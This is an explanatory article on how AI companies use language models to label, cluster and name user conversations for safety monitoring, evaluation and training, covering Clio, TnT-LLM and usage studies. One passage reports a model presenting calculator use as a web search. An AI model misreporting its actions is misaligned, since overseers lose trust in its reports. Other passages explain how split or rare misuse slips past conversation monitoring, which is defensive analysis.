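# Using language models to categorize user requests for AI safety training, evaluation and monitoring

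## What these systems do and why companies use them

Companies that run AI assistants use language models to sort user requests into named categories. A set of these categories is called a taxonomy, and it often has levels that run from broad to narrow. Companies use taxonomies to look for misuse, choose what to measure before they release a new model, and decide which situations new training data should cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published accounts of the practice, and their methods differ considerably.

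Suppose someone pastes her CV into an assistant and writes, "I was out of work for two years looking after my father. How do I put that?" The company's log then holds her name, her employers, her phone number and a fact about her family. A language model, here called the labeller, reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done. The question and its answers together are called a facet. The answer might be "asks how to present a career gap on a CV", which leaves out her name and her father. Software groups this summary with others that mean nearly the same thing, and a model gives the group a title, such as "Explain employment gaps in job applications". That title may fall under a broader one, such as "Career advice". An analyst sees the titles and counts, but normally not the CV.

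A monitoring team can compare a conversation's category with the output of a safety classifier, a model that flags single conversations as possibly breaking the usage rules. If the classifier flags many conversations about résumés, the classifier is probably at fault. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reported that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged innocent requests for résumé advice, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details that also appear when someone is tracking a target.

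A team testing an unreleased model can take the same conversation, delete the old reply and have the new model write another. A grader, a language model that scores responses against written criteria, then checks whether the new reply invents a job to fill the gap. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests of this kind that used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour. Unlike the CV category, these categories sort the model's failures rather than users' requests.

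If the assistant keeps refusing to work on CVs because they contain personal data, the company can commission new CV requests from people or models and train on those, so the woman's own conversation need not enter the training data. *Clio* (Willison, 2024) quotes a video interview in which members of the team behind Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping and describing conversations, described this approach to needless refusals.

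### The working parts

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and gives a probability for every word that could come next. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further to respond well to instructions. After the second stage, the same model can serve as assistant, labeller or grader with only a change of instructions, which is convenient but also leads to one of the harder problems with these taxonomies.

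An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The numbers work like map coordinates, except that there are hundreds instead of two. The model that produces them is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so a question in Spanish about career gaps should land near the same question in English, even if the two share no words. A cluster is a group of conversations whose summaries have similar embeddings. Clustering does not require a list of topics beforehand. A classifier assigns each text to one of several categories that somebody has already defined. It can be a large language model with the definitions in its instructions, or a small program that is cheap to run and has learned from labelled examples.

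### Why people do not simply read the logs

According to Chatterji and colleagues, consumer users of ChatGPT sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. A person spending ten seconds on each message could read 2,880 in eight hours, so reading one day's messages would take more than 900,000 people. Companies do sample, but a few thousand conversations read by hand will probably contain no instance of something that happens once in a hundred thousand. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

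Privacy would be an obstacle even if paying people to read messages cost little. People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. No researcher in the ChatGPT study saw any messages. One model removed identifying details, others assigned labels, and the researchers worked only with the labels. The most detailed set of labels applied to messages had only 333 categories, so the labels could contain little information about any one person.

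Human reviewers would also face repetitive work and sometimes distressing material. Tamkin and colleagues raise this as an ethical concern but offer no data on it. Anthropic still lets a few authorised staff read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking the rules.

### Discovered and fixed taxonomies

A company can build a discovered taxonomy by grouping similar conversations and naming the groups. Or it can use a fixed taxonomy, writing the categories in advance and having a labeller assign each conversation to one.

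Discovery is good for finding what nobody thought to look for. When Anthropic ran Clio over a million conversations with its assistant Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%, but there were also thousands of smaller, less predictable clusters. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a plain-language account of the system, mentions disaster preparedness, dream interpretation and counting the r's in "strawberry", which is unlikely to appear on a list of categories written in advance. Discovery also helps detect abuse. One cluster exposed a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam. No single conversation in it broke the rules, so checking each one against a list of forbidden requests would have missed the network.

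Discovered categories are much worse for counting. A second run on new data can produce categories with different boundaries and titles. Tamkin and colleagues warn that even within one run, several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so the size of any one cluster can understate how common that behaviour is. Very rare events may not form a cluster.

The ChatGPT study is the main published example of a fixed taxonomy. Chatterji and colleagues drew one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, had a model assign it to one of 24 categories, and grouped the categories into seven topics. They found that Writing fell from 36% of use in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%. Such a trend is meaningful only if the category definitions don't change between the two dates, and a fixed taxonomy at least keeps their wording the same.

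The drawback is that the people who write the list decide what can appear in the results. Requests they did not foresee end up under "Other" or in a category where they do not belong. They also decide where one category ends and another begins. The invented CV request could reasonably go under "Edit or Critique Provided Text", in the Writing topic, or "How-To Advice", in Practical Guidance. A rule can settle which to use, but a different rule would move every such conversation to the other topic and change the published shares of both.

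Comparing figures across companies is even harder. Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. Chatterji and colleagues think the gap is partly due to different users, but they also point out that the Claude figure covers only conversations that might involve an occupational task, so the two percentages have different denominators.

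Many working systems combine the two approaches. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers built the categories for the company's workplace assistant by merging a list a model derived from public conversations with one written by product managers. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests for the 20 known kinds of bad behaviour and also runs an open search for new ones. OpenAI says this search would have caught "calculator hacking" before release. In that case, a model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. Counting known categories while continuing to look for new ones seems the sensible default.

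### How the practice developed

Researchers were categorizing user requests before chatbots existed. In the early 2000s, they read samples of search-engine queries and sorted them by hand into types, such as looking for a particular site, looking for information or wanting to buy something. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that became standard, in which experts write the categories, people label a small sample, and a classifier learns from that sample. Safety teams similarly worked from experts' lists of what could go wrong, so they could test only for harms that someone had already named.

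Topic modelling reversed the order, with software first grouping texts by their shared words or their embeddings and people then trying to say what each group was about. This scaled well, but the groups were so hard to describe that critics compared the work to reading tea leaves. The method is still used, now with language models describing the groups. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a study of users of a commercial assistant, uses standard topic-modelling software to form the groups and a language model to write a plain-English description of each.

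By 2023 language models could write the taxonomy itself. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, Shah, White and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a thousand conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and arrived at five categories: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure. They repeated this ten times with each of three models, and most runs produced the same five, which they took as evidence that the categories were stable. Some of the agreement came from the researchers' own choices, which weakens this evidence. Their original instructions asked for between four and six categories, and they adjusted some labels by hand before comparing runs, changing "Finding" to "Information Retrieval", for example. The models' categories varied more at a second, finer level.

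In March 2024, Wan and colleagues, a Microsoft group with many of the same members, removed most of the human work. In their system, a model drafts a taxonomy from one batch of summaries and revises it batch by batch. The model then labels a larger sample, and a small, cheap classifier trained on those labels labels everything else.

Anthropic published Clio in December 2024. Tamkin and colleagues say that its core techniques were not new and that others had already built systems to embed, cluster and summarise text. Clio applied these techniques to a company's private traffic, with privacy filters between the conversations and the analyst, and Anthropic used the results in its safety work. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it let three outside research institutions run their own studies through it.

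OpenAI's usage study followed in September 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* connected such findings to training in some detail. The company sorted about 38,000 requests for advice into nine domains, found that Claude agreed too readily with people who asked about relationships, and wrote practice scenarios for its next models. In June 2026, OpenAI published an account of replaying old conversations with unreleased models.

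### WildChat, the public stand-in

Almost all of this work rests on logs that outsiders cannot see. The usual substitute is *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, in 68 languages. English made up 53% of the turns. Because people may read these conversations, researchers can compare a model's labels with human ones. OpenAI used WildChat this way to check the labels in its ChatGPT study.

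WildChat is a poor sample of ordinary use. Users needed no account, and more than 10% of their turns were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic detectors. One detector flagged 8.1% of user turns and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. When Zhao and colleagues looked at cases that a single detector had flagged, most were toxic, so each detector's fixed categories missed toxic turns that the other caught. Anthropic notes that public datasets in general lean towards casual use. In a later, larger release of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the data and used only conversations from before September 2024.

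WildChat also shows that results can depend heavily on who sorts the conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran a ready-made classifier on a sample of a thousand conversations and put coding at 6.7% of the English ones. Tamkin and colleagues used categories discovered by Clio and put coding at 15–25% of each dataset they examined, including WildChat. The samples differ, which may account for part of the gap.

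### Five tests

How far a company can rely on a taxonomy for safety decisions depends on five tests. The labels have to be correct, meaning that a careful person who read the CV conversation would put it in the same category. The categories have to cover the full range of requests, and so does the sample of conversations. The ChatGPT study's sample left out business customers, people who had opted out of training and anyone who gave an age under 18. Personal details have to stay hidden from whoever reads the results. The categories also have to be stable over time, so that "Career advice" still covers the same conversations next year, after the company has replaced the labeller with a newer model.

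Current practice has the most trouble meeting the last test, independence from the model being judged. Claude summarises conversations with Claude and names the groups, and in the personal-guidance work a separate copy of Claude graded the practice responses used to train later Claude models. Shah and colleagues warned in 2023 that an "undesirable feedback loop" may arise when a language model both writes a taxonomy and applies it to the logs. They relied on human experts and assessors to guard against it.

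## Choosing the conversations and knowing which are left out

Coverage depends first on which conversations the labeller reads. No company has published a taxonomy that covers all its traffic. For Signals, its public statistics on ChatGPT use, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages from each month between July 2024 and December 2025. At the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, that is about one message in 790,000. A sample of this size can still measure common topics accurately. If a topic makes up 24% of messages, a random sample of 100,000 will usually estimate its share to within 0.3 percentage points. Larger errors come from how a company draws its sample and which conversations it leaves out.

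### Sampling replies or sampling conversations

Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations for Clio in two ways. To list the most common uses of Claude, they picked a million conversations at random, so short and long conversations had the same chance of selection. To compare languages, they picked Claude's replies at random, and when several came from one conversation, they kept only the latest. Long conversations were more likely to enter this second sample because they contain more replies.

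Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations in a day, most of them quick questions and the rest long coding sessions.

| | Quick questions | Coding sessions | Coding share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Replies in each | 2 | 18 | |
| Total replies | 1,800 | 1,800 | 50% |

An analyst who samples conversations will report that about 10% of use is coding. If she samples replies instead, she will report about half, because coding conversations contain more replies on average. The exact figure depends on how many replies she draws if she keeps each conversation only once. With 36 replies out of 3,600, she will seldom draw the same conversation twice, and coding comes to about 48%. If she drew all 3,600, removing the duplicates would leave every conversation in the sample once, and the share would again be about 10%.

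Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A team that wants to know how often people bring CVs to the assistant should sample conversations. A team estimating how often a model invents facts probably wants to sample replies, since each reply is another chance to invent something. Neither method counts how many people are involved. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan*, collected complete chat histories from 1,252 users. The mean was 162 conversations per user but the median was only 60, so the heaviest users account for a disproportionate share of a pooled sample.

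Sampling replies also means that the labeller reads the transcript only up to the selected reply, which on average falls about halfway through. If a user makes a harmful request near the end, the labeller will usually miss it.

The ChatGPT usage study sampled one message per conversation. For Signals, OpenAI switched to sampling messages directly, and it notes that some reported shares differ as a result. Readers who combine the two series could easily miss this and mistake the change in method for a change in how people use ChatGPT.

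The dates a sample covers also affect which requests appear in it. Tamkin and colleagues took their million conversations from eight days in October 2024. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of a year of ChatGPT conversations, found that questions about schoolwork rise in late August, dip at Thanksgiving and fall by half over the winter break. A sample from October therefore probably contains more homework than one from late December.

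### Screening

Sometimes a team wants conversations about only one subject. In the months before the 2024 US general election, Anthropic's safety staff were looking for kinds of election misuse that they had not anticipated, but most of Claude's traffic was irrelevant. They screened it with a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, which answered yes or no to whether each conversation related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election "at all (even if only loosely)" (Tamkin et al.). Clio then grouped only the conversations that got a yes.

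Staff reviewed the clusters, reran Clio on some, read a limited number of conversations and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

The loose wording was sensible because wrongly rejecting a conversation does more damage than wrongly accepting one. If the screener accepts a conversation about a student council, an analyst will see the resulting cluster and can ignore it, but no later step can recover a relevant conversation that the screener rejected.

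Suppose a million conversations include 20,000 about the election, and the screener catches 95% of them. The missing 1,000 matter little if they resemble the other 19,000. But they may nearly all be of one kind, such as requests to write fifty friendly comments as different neighbours about Dave's plans for the schools, in conversations that never mention that Dave is a candidate. That whole category would then be missing from the clusters, and accuracy checks on the clusters won't reveal this because they use only conversations the screener caught.

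A reviewer can look for mistakes by checking a sample of the rejected conversations, but this takes a lot of reading. In the example, about one in 980 rejected conversations was rejected by mistake, so a reviewer who read 1,000 would expect to find one. A stronger model could check them instead, although it may miss some of the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues publish accuracy figures for Clio's summaries, concern ratings and clusters, but not for the screener.

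### Traffic outside the sample

Business use is the most obvious gap. The Clio results that Tamkin and colleagues published cover only Claude's Free and Pro plans, not business plans or the API, through which developers connect their own software to a model. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only a few authorised staff can see the results. Those runs exclude trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations.

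OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has a similar gap. It covers only individual plans, and warns that leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI also does not use business customers' inputs and outputs to improve its models unless the organisation opts in, so any training or evaluation data it takes from real business requests comes from organisations that volunteered, which may not be typical.

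Signals also leaves out users who opted out and users under 18, as the usage study did, and OpenAI removes deleted conversations and accounts it has deactivated or banned. Excluding banned accounts probably makes little difference to a study of how people use ChatGPT at work, but it would remove many of the most relevant people from a study of misuse.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the samples for three outside studies. Each sample had about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Two studies used ordinary chats from individual plans. For the third, on the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Programmers who work on confidential code are presumably less likely to agree.

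Agent conversations are hard to sample because a coding agent may read dozens of files and run several programs after one instruction, so one conversation can contain far more activity than a chat. Companies mostly study this traffic separately. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so fewer than two sessions per person over seven months suggests that the sample covers only a small part of their use. Because the sessions were interactive, the sample probably also omits agents that run without a user present. The three outside studies included no API traffic, so they missed the agents that businesses build into their own products. A taxonomy based on consumer chat could therefore cover topics such as dream interpretation in detail but have no category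 for agents that delete a company's files.

### Requests that one label does not capture

Parts of a sampled conversation may still go uncounted. Clio puts each conversation in a single cluster, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations spanned several topics. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would include about 25,000 conversations with at least one uncounted topic. If the woman with the CV goes on to ask how to cope with her father's death, her conversation may count only as career advice.

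Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 conversations with their summaries and found that the labeller's main failure was dropping requests from long conversations with several topics. It usually kept the more harmful requests, if there were any. This helps a team looking for misuse, but it makes the sample less reliable for studying ordinary second topics.

Figures from Rutgers University suggest how much a topic can be undercounted when each conversation is given only one subject. Health made up 10.2% of ChatGPT conversations when a model named one main subject for each, but 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health. Part of the gap comes from the classifier's broader definition of health, which includes emotional support. But emotional support makes up only 20% of those health conversations, and removing it still leaves about 17.6%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes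 from conversations in which health was a secondary subject. A company that needs to know how common a topic is should therefore check every conversation for that topic separately.

People can also spread one project over several conversations. A man tracking a woman he doesn't know might ask how to read the location data in a photo in one conversation, when a certain gym opens in another, and for a message that would get her to confirm her address in a third. Each request looks ordinary on its own. If the company samples one conversation in a hundred, the chance that all three enter the sample is one in a million, and if they did, Clio would probably put them in three different clusters. If he used three companies' assistants, no single company would have all three conversations.

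A request may also not reveal the user's intent. A parent worried about a child and a man spying on his girlfriend can type the same question about reading someone else's messages. Under Clio's instructions, the labeller assumes neither good nor bad faith, which is reasonable but puts both requests in the same category. Tamkin and colleagues list unstated intent and requests split between models as limits that better engineering will not remove.

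### Rare behaviour

A kind of request can make up a tiny percentage of messages and still occur often. If one in every 100,000 ChatGPT messages in June 2025 had been a particular kind of dangerous request, there would have been 26,000 such messages a day. At the same rate, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain 2.5 cases on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none.

A behaviour that appears in only two or three conversations will not form a category. To protect privacy, Anthropic sets an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of users and conversations a cluster must contain before anyone may see it. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a behaviour would have to occur in one conversation in 5,000 to reach it on average in a sample of 250,000, and it would still fall short nearly half the time. To have a 95% chance of reaching 50, it would have to occur in about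 one conversation in 4,000.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that Clio puts all the cases in one cluster, when it can spread them over several. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a rare behaviour may be kept, but inside a broader group whose title does not mention it.

A larger sample would help. If a type of request appears in one in 100,000 conversations, a team needs five million conversations to expect 50 cases. Processing them would cost about $2,400 at the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024. Screening can make the cases easier to find. If a screener catches all 50 and wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the other conversations, the team ends up with about 5,050 conversations, of which about one in a hundred is a real case. But screening only works if someone already knows what to screen for.

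Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the threshold, but Tamkin and colleagues say it is still not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A company therefore also needs safety classifiers that check conversations one at a time. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the number of clusters Clio uses, because an abuser could use that number to estimate how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

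### Other groups of users

A company's logs cover only its own customers, so it helps to compare them with data from elsewhere. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations from a website where people compare models. Coding was common in both, as it was on Claude.ai, but the other main uses differed. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models can do and where they refuse, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. A safety team that took its misuse categories from LMSYS-Chat-1M would probably learn more about people testing a model's limits than about people who intended to use the harmful answers.

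Donated histories show yet another mix of uses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their ChatGPT histories, and collected 202,590 conversations. When they applied the 24 categories from OpenAI's usage study, technical help was 5.5 percentage points below OpenAI's global average. They then used software to group the conversations without preset categories. Health and wellness was the largest theme in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and religious questions formed groups in Nigeria and Pakistan. The fixed taxonomy had placed such uses under broad headings like Seeking Information. Compared with this sample, WildChat overstated programming by a factor of four to seven.

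This sample is also skewed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for pay, which probably helps explain why finance and ways to earn money online made up 10–17% of the conversations.

For its much larger study, Rutgers University recruited an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States, who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about one conversation per person per week. A language model read only the person's side of each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28. Health was the most common subject, ahead of work and making images. Health is much harder to see in OpenAI's public figures because OpenAI puts it under Practical Guidance, together with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas.

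The panel also shows that a broad category title can mislead. About one conversation in 13 involved politics, government or law. In 53% of these, people asked about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concerned society at large.

Everyone in the panel agreed to share a year of conversations, and people who use ChatGPT for fraud presumably don't volunteer. The panel is therefore a better guide to ordinary use than to misuse.

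Donated histories also let researchers follow the same people over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants increasingly used ChatGPT for health and mental health, and that conversations in which they followed the model's suggestion quadrupled over the period. Some user requests in a taxonomy may therefore have started as the assistant's idea. The Anthropic studies could not follow people this way because Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study.

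A sample contains few conversations in less common languages, just as it contains few examples of rare behaviour. A language used in 0.1% of conversations contributes about 250 to a sample of 250,000. Clio writes its summaries in English, so it can still group a Georgian speaker's question about mortgages with similar questions asked in English. But if Georgian made up 0.1% of conversations, a topic that only Georgian speakers raise would have to appear in a fifth of those 250 to reach a threshold of 50. Tamkin and colleagues used a larger sample of about 2.3 million conversations to compare languages.

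There is little evidence on how well Clio handles real conversations in these languages. Tamkin and colleagues tested it in 15 languages, and accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. But Claude wrote the test conversations, which probably contained less slang and fewer spelling mistakes than real ones. The 15 languages did not include Urdu, although translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found in Pakistan.

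### What to publish about the sample

Anthropic says it publishes each outside study's questions, its rules for including conversations, the products sampled, the number of conversations, and the length of the sampling period. It also reports how much its staff held back after reviewing the results. In the Stanford study, for example, they redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters, which contained 4.28% of the conversations. OpenAI publishes its classifier prompts and explains how it weights messages to correct for changes in its logging.

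Exclusion rules need exact wording. In one document, OpenAI describes a sample of accounts with a declared age of at least 18. In another, covering the same months, it describes a sample that excludes users who report an age under 18. As worded, only the second rule keeps people who gave no age.

Anyone who publishes a taxonomy should also say whether the percentages count people, conversations, messages or replies, and roughly what share of the company's total traffic comes from the sampled products. If there was a screener, readers need its exact question and an estimate of how many relevant conversations it rejected. They also need to know what happened to conversations with several topics.

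Finally, the publisher should estimate how common a behaviour had to be to get its own category. An exact figure might help abusers stay below it, but readers could use a rough one to judge how much to infer from a category's absence. If the threshold were one in 5,000 messages, a behaviour missing from the taxonomy could still account for up to 520,000 ChatGPT messages a day at the June 2025 rate.

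## Turning conversations into named categories

Once a company has its sample, it needs a way to group similar requests. Clio is the best documented method, because Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and nearly all its settings. One WildChat conversation shows how the 2024 version worked. A user pasted in a quiz question about which item in a list "was NOT an issue that the Colonists had with England (1 Point)".

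### From transcript to summary

Clio first gives the facet question to the labeller, which in 2024 was the small model Claude 3 Haiku. For requests, the question was "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The labeller had to answer in English, in at most two sentences. Clio also supplied the opening words, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", for the model to complete. This presumably helps with grouping, since summaries that start the same way differ mainly in what the user wanted.

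For the quiz question, the model wrote that the user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about the history of the colonies and their relationship with England. (It should have left out "England", because Anthropic's instructions forbid proper nouns, to protect privacy.) The summary also omitted "(1 Point)", the only sign that the user may have been taking a graded test. Clio groups the summaries without going back to the transcripts, so a team interested in cheating loses its best clue at the first step.

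A different question would have kept different details. Tamkin and colleagues give "What is the user's prompting style?" as an alternative, which might group the quiz with other pasted-in text, whatever its subject. Someone could also ask directly whether the user seems to be taking a test. In the current system, Anthropic Insights, researchers choose the facets for each study. Anthropic tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions and clusters only the answers to open-ended ones. Some facets, such as the number of messages, don't need a model.

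The choice of question is probably the most important decision in the whole process, because it determines what "similar" means in every later step.

### Grouping the summaries

Clio runs each summary through a public embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2, which turns it into 768 numbers. Each summary is then a point in a space with 768 dimensions. To divide the points into clusters, Clio uses k-means, a standard algorithm in which *k* is the number of clusters and somebody has to choose it beforehand. The algorithm looks for the division that makes this sum as small as possible:

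J = Σ (over clusters j) Σ (over points x in cluster j) ‖x − μ_j‖²

Here μ_j is the centre of cluster j, the average of its points, and ‖x − μ_j‖ is the straight-line distance from a point to that centre. J is small when every summary lies close to the centre of its cluster. Because the distances are squared, one distant point adds much more to the sum than several slightly misplaced ones.

The algorithm starts with k centres, often at random positions. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster.

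Suppose five summaries lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 10 and 12, and k is 2. If the centres start at 1 and 2, the first centre gets only the point at 1 and the second gets the other four. The centres move to 1 and 6.75. The points at 2 and 3 are now nearer the first centre, so they switch, and the centres move to 2 and 11. No point switches after that, and J is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Neither step can make J larger, so the process always ends, but not always at the best division. Different starting positions can produce different clusters from the same data. Wan and colleagues ran k-means ten times and kept the run with the most compact and best-separated clusters.

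J can't be used to choose k, because adding clusters can always lower it. In the example, J falls to 2 with three clusters and to zero with five, because every summary then has its own cluster. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample and sometimes uses many thousands of clusters. A larger k might separate students who answer quizzes from teachers who write them, but it would also leave more clusters below the aggregation threshold, where nobody can see them.

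Tamkin and colleagues say k-means works surprisingly well even though types of conversation blend into one another. I take that overlap as a warning about the categories k-means produces.

The boundary between two clusters often separates very similar conversations, so a cluster's exact size depends partly on where the algorithm happened to place it. K-means also assigns every summary to a cluster, however unusual the summary is.

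### Naming a cluster

A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are nearest to its centre. The outside summaries discourage names that are too broad. If the model saw only the summaries about history quizzes, it might choose "Help with history", which would also fit a neighbouring cluster of history essays.

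The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. People set further criteria for each facet. For requests, the name must be phrased as a command, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party". Anthropic also asks for names specific enough to act on, and gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good example and "Help with homework" as a poor one.

The quiz question ended up in a cluster named "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics". The name is accurate, but it covers both a student who wants the answers and a teacher who is writing the test. The summaries of their requests share most of their vocabulary, which is probably why k-means put them together.

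Fifty summaries are half of a cluster of 100 but only 1% of a cluster of 5,000. If 2% of a large cluster is about something unusual, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 36% of the time. If one or two examples do appear, they will hardly affect a name that has to fit the other 48 or 49 summaries. The names also vary by chance. Anthropic ran the naming model at a temperature of 1, which allows much more random variation in wording than the 0.2 it used for summaries.

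### Building the levels

Nobody can take in a list of several thousand clusters, so Clio arranges them in levels. The target size of each level follows from this rule:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

L is the number of levels, n_l is the number of categories at level l, and n_base and n_top are the numbers of categories at the bottom and top levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and 3 levels, the right-hand side is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1. Each level has a tenth as many categories as the one below it, so the levels have 1,000, 100 and 10 categories. The exponent contains L−1 because L levels have L−1 steps between them. With four levels, the ratio would be about 0.215 and the levels would have 1,000, 215, 46 and 10 categories.

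These numbers are only targets. Anthropic's prompts let the model propose anything from half to one and a half times the target, so the middle level could have between 50 and 150 categories. (Elsewhere, Tamkin and colleagues write the range as n_l ± 1.5n_l. That would allow a negative number of categories and is presumably a slip.)

To get from 1,000 clusters to 100, Clio works through these steps:

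1. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses k-means again, this time to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each. A thousand clusters make about 25 neighbourhoods. The full list might be too long for the model to read at once.
2. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposes broader categories. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that a theme on the border is not counted twice or missed.
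3. Claude merges proposals from different neighbourhoods that mean nearly the same thing.
4. Claude assigns each of the 1,000 clusters to the one broader category that fits it best. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time, because their order could influence the choice.
5. Claude renames each broader category to match the clusters it actually received.

Clio then repeats the process on the 100 new categories to get 10. In the second and third steps, Anthropic also prompts the model to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which could bias the result.

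This is where the quiz question went:

| Level | Name |
| --- | --- |
| Base level | "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics" |
| Middle level | "Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects" |
| Top level | "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development" |

Someone who saw only the top level would probably not guess that it included requests for quiz answers. The levels also do not always get broader. Another WildChat user wanted to add a father character to Minecraft, and the base and top categories for that conversation have the same name, "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". The middle category is broader than both because it also includes gameplay. A likely cause is the renaming step, in which Claude gets the names one level down but does not compare the new name with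 the rest of the hierarchy.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried purely mathematical ways of building the hierarchy, including one that repeatedly joins the closest clusters. They judged the results worse but give no figures.

### What a run cost in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at the prices of the time. Summaries accounted for $45.00 of that, naming 1,000 clusters for $3.75, and building the hierarchy for $0.06.

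The estimate is rough and probably too low. It includes a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input to the naming model. But 100 summaries for each of 1,000 clusters, at 100 tokens per summary, would be ten million tokens, which would add $27. That would bring the total to about $76, still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation. Both models are now out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

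Newer systems still use a cheap model for the bulk of the work and a stronger one to name the categories. *TaxCE* (2026) describes one such system, which builds taxonomies from material such as customer surveys and transcripts. Its cheap model runs on the company's own machines and reads every document. That model can also extract several passages from one document and label each with its own intent, so a customer with two complaints can count under both. This is harder with Clio, which writes a single summary of each conversation.

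### Letting a model draft the list

TnT-LLM, a Microsoft system from Wan and colleagues, creates its categories without clusters. People tell the language model what the taxonomy is for and how many categories they want. In the published test, the researchers asked for 10 categories of intent (what the user was trying to do) and 25 of domain (the subject).

The researchers drafted the taxonomy from 60% of their 9,592 Bing chatbot conversations, enough for about 29 batches of 200. A model first summarised each conversation in about 20 words, using instructions that stated the taxonomy's purpose. It was then prompted to draft a list of categories from the first batch of summaries. For each later batch, the model judged how well the current list fitted the new summaries, described any problems and revised the list. A final prompt had the model check the list's format and quality.

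The outcome depends partly on chance, so the researchers ran the process ten times and had a model choose the best list by testing the candidates on held-out conversations. People then lightly edited the wording. The process needed a model that was strong for its time. GPT-4 completed all ten runs for both lists, but GPT-3.5 completed only one run for the domain list, mostly because it kept exceeding the maximum number of categories.

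The final lists contain definitions that a labeller can apply to new conversations. "General Solution and Advice Seeking" covers non-technical problems, while "Technical Assistance and Problem Solving" covers technical ones. For the woman with the gap in her CV, the intent would probably be "General Solution and Advice Seeking" and the domain "Job and Career Advice". GPT-4 labelled about 48,000 conversations this way, and the researchers used its labels to train small classifiers. The best of these agreed with human labels about as often as GPT-4 did.

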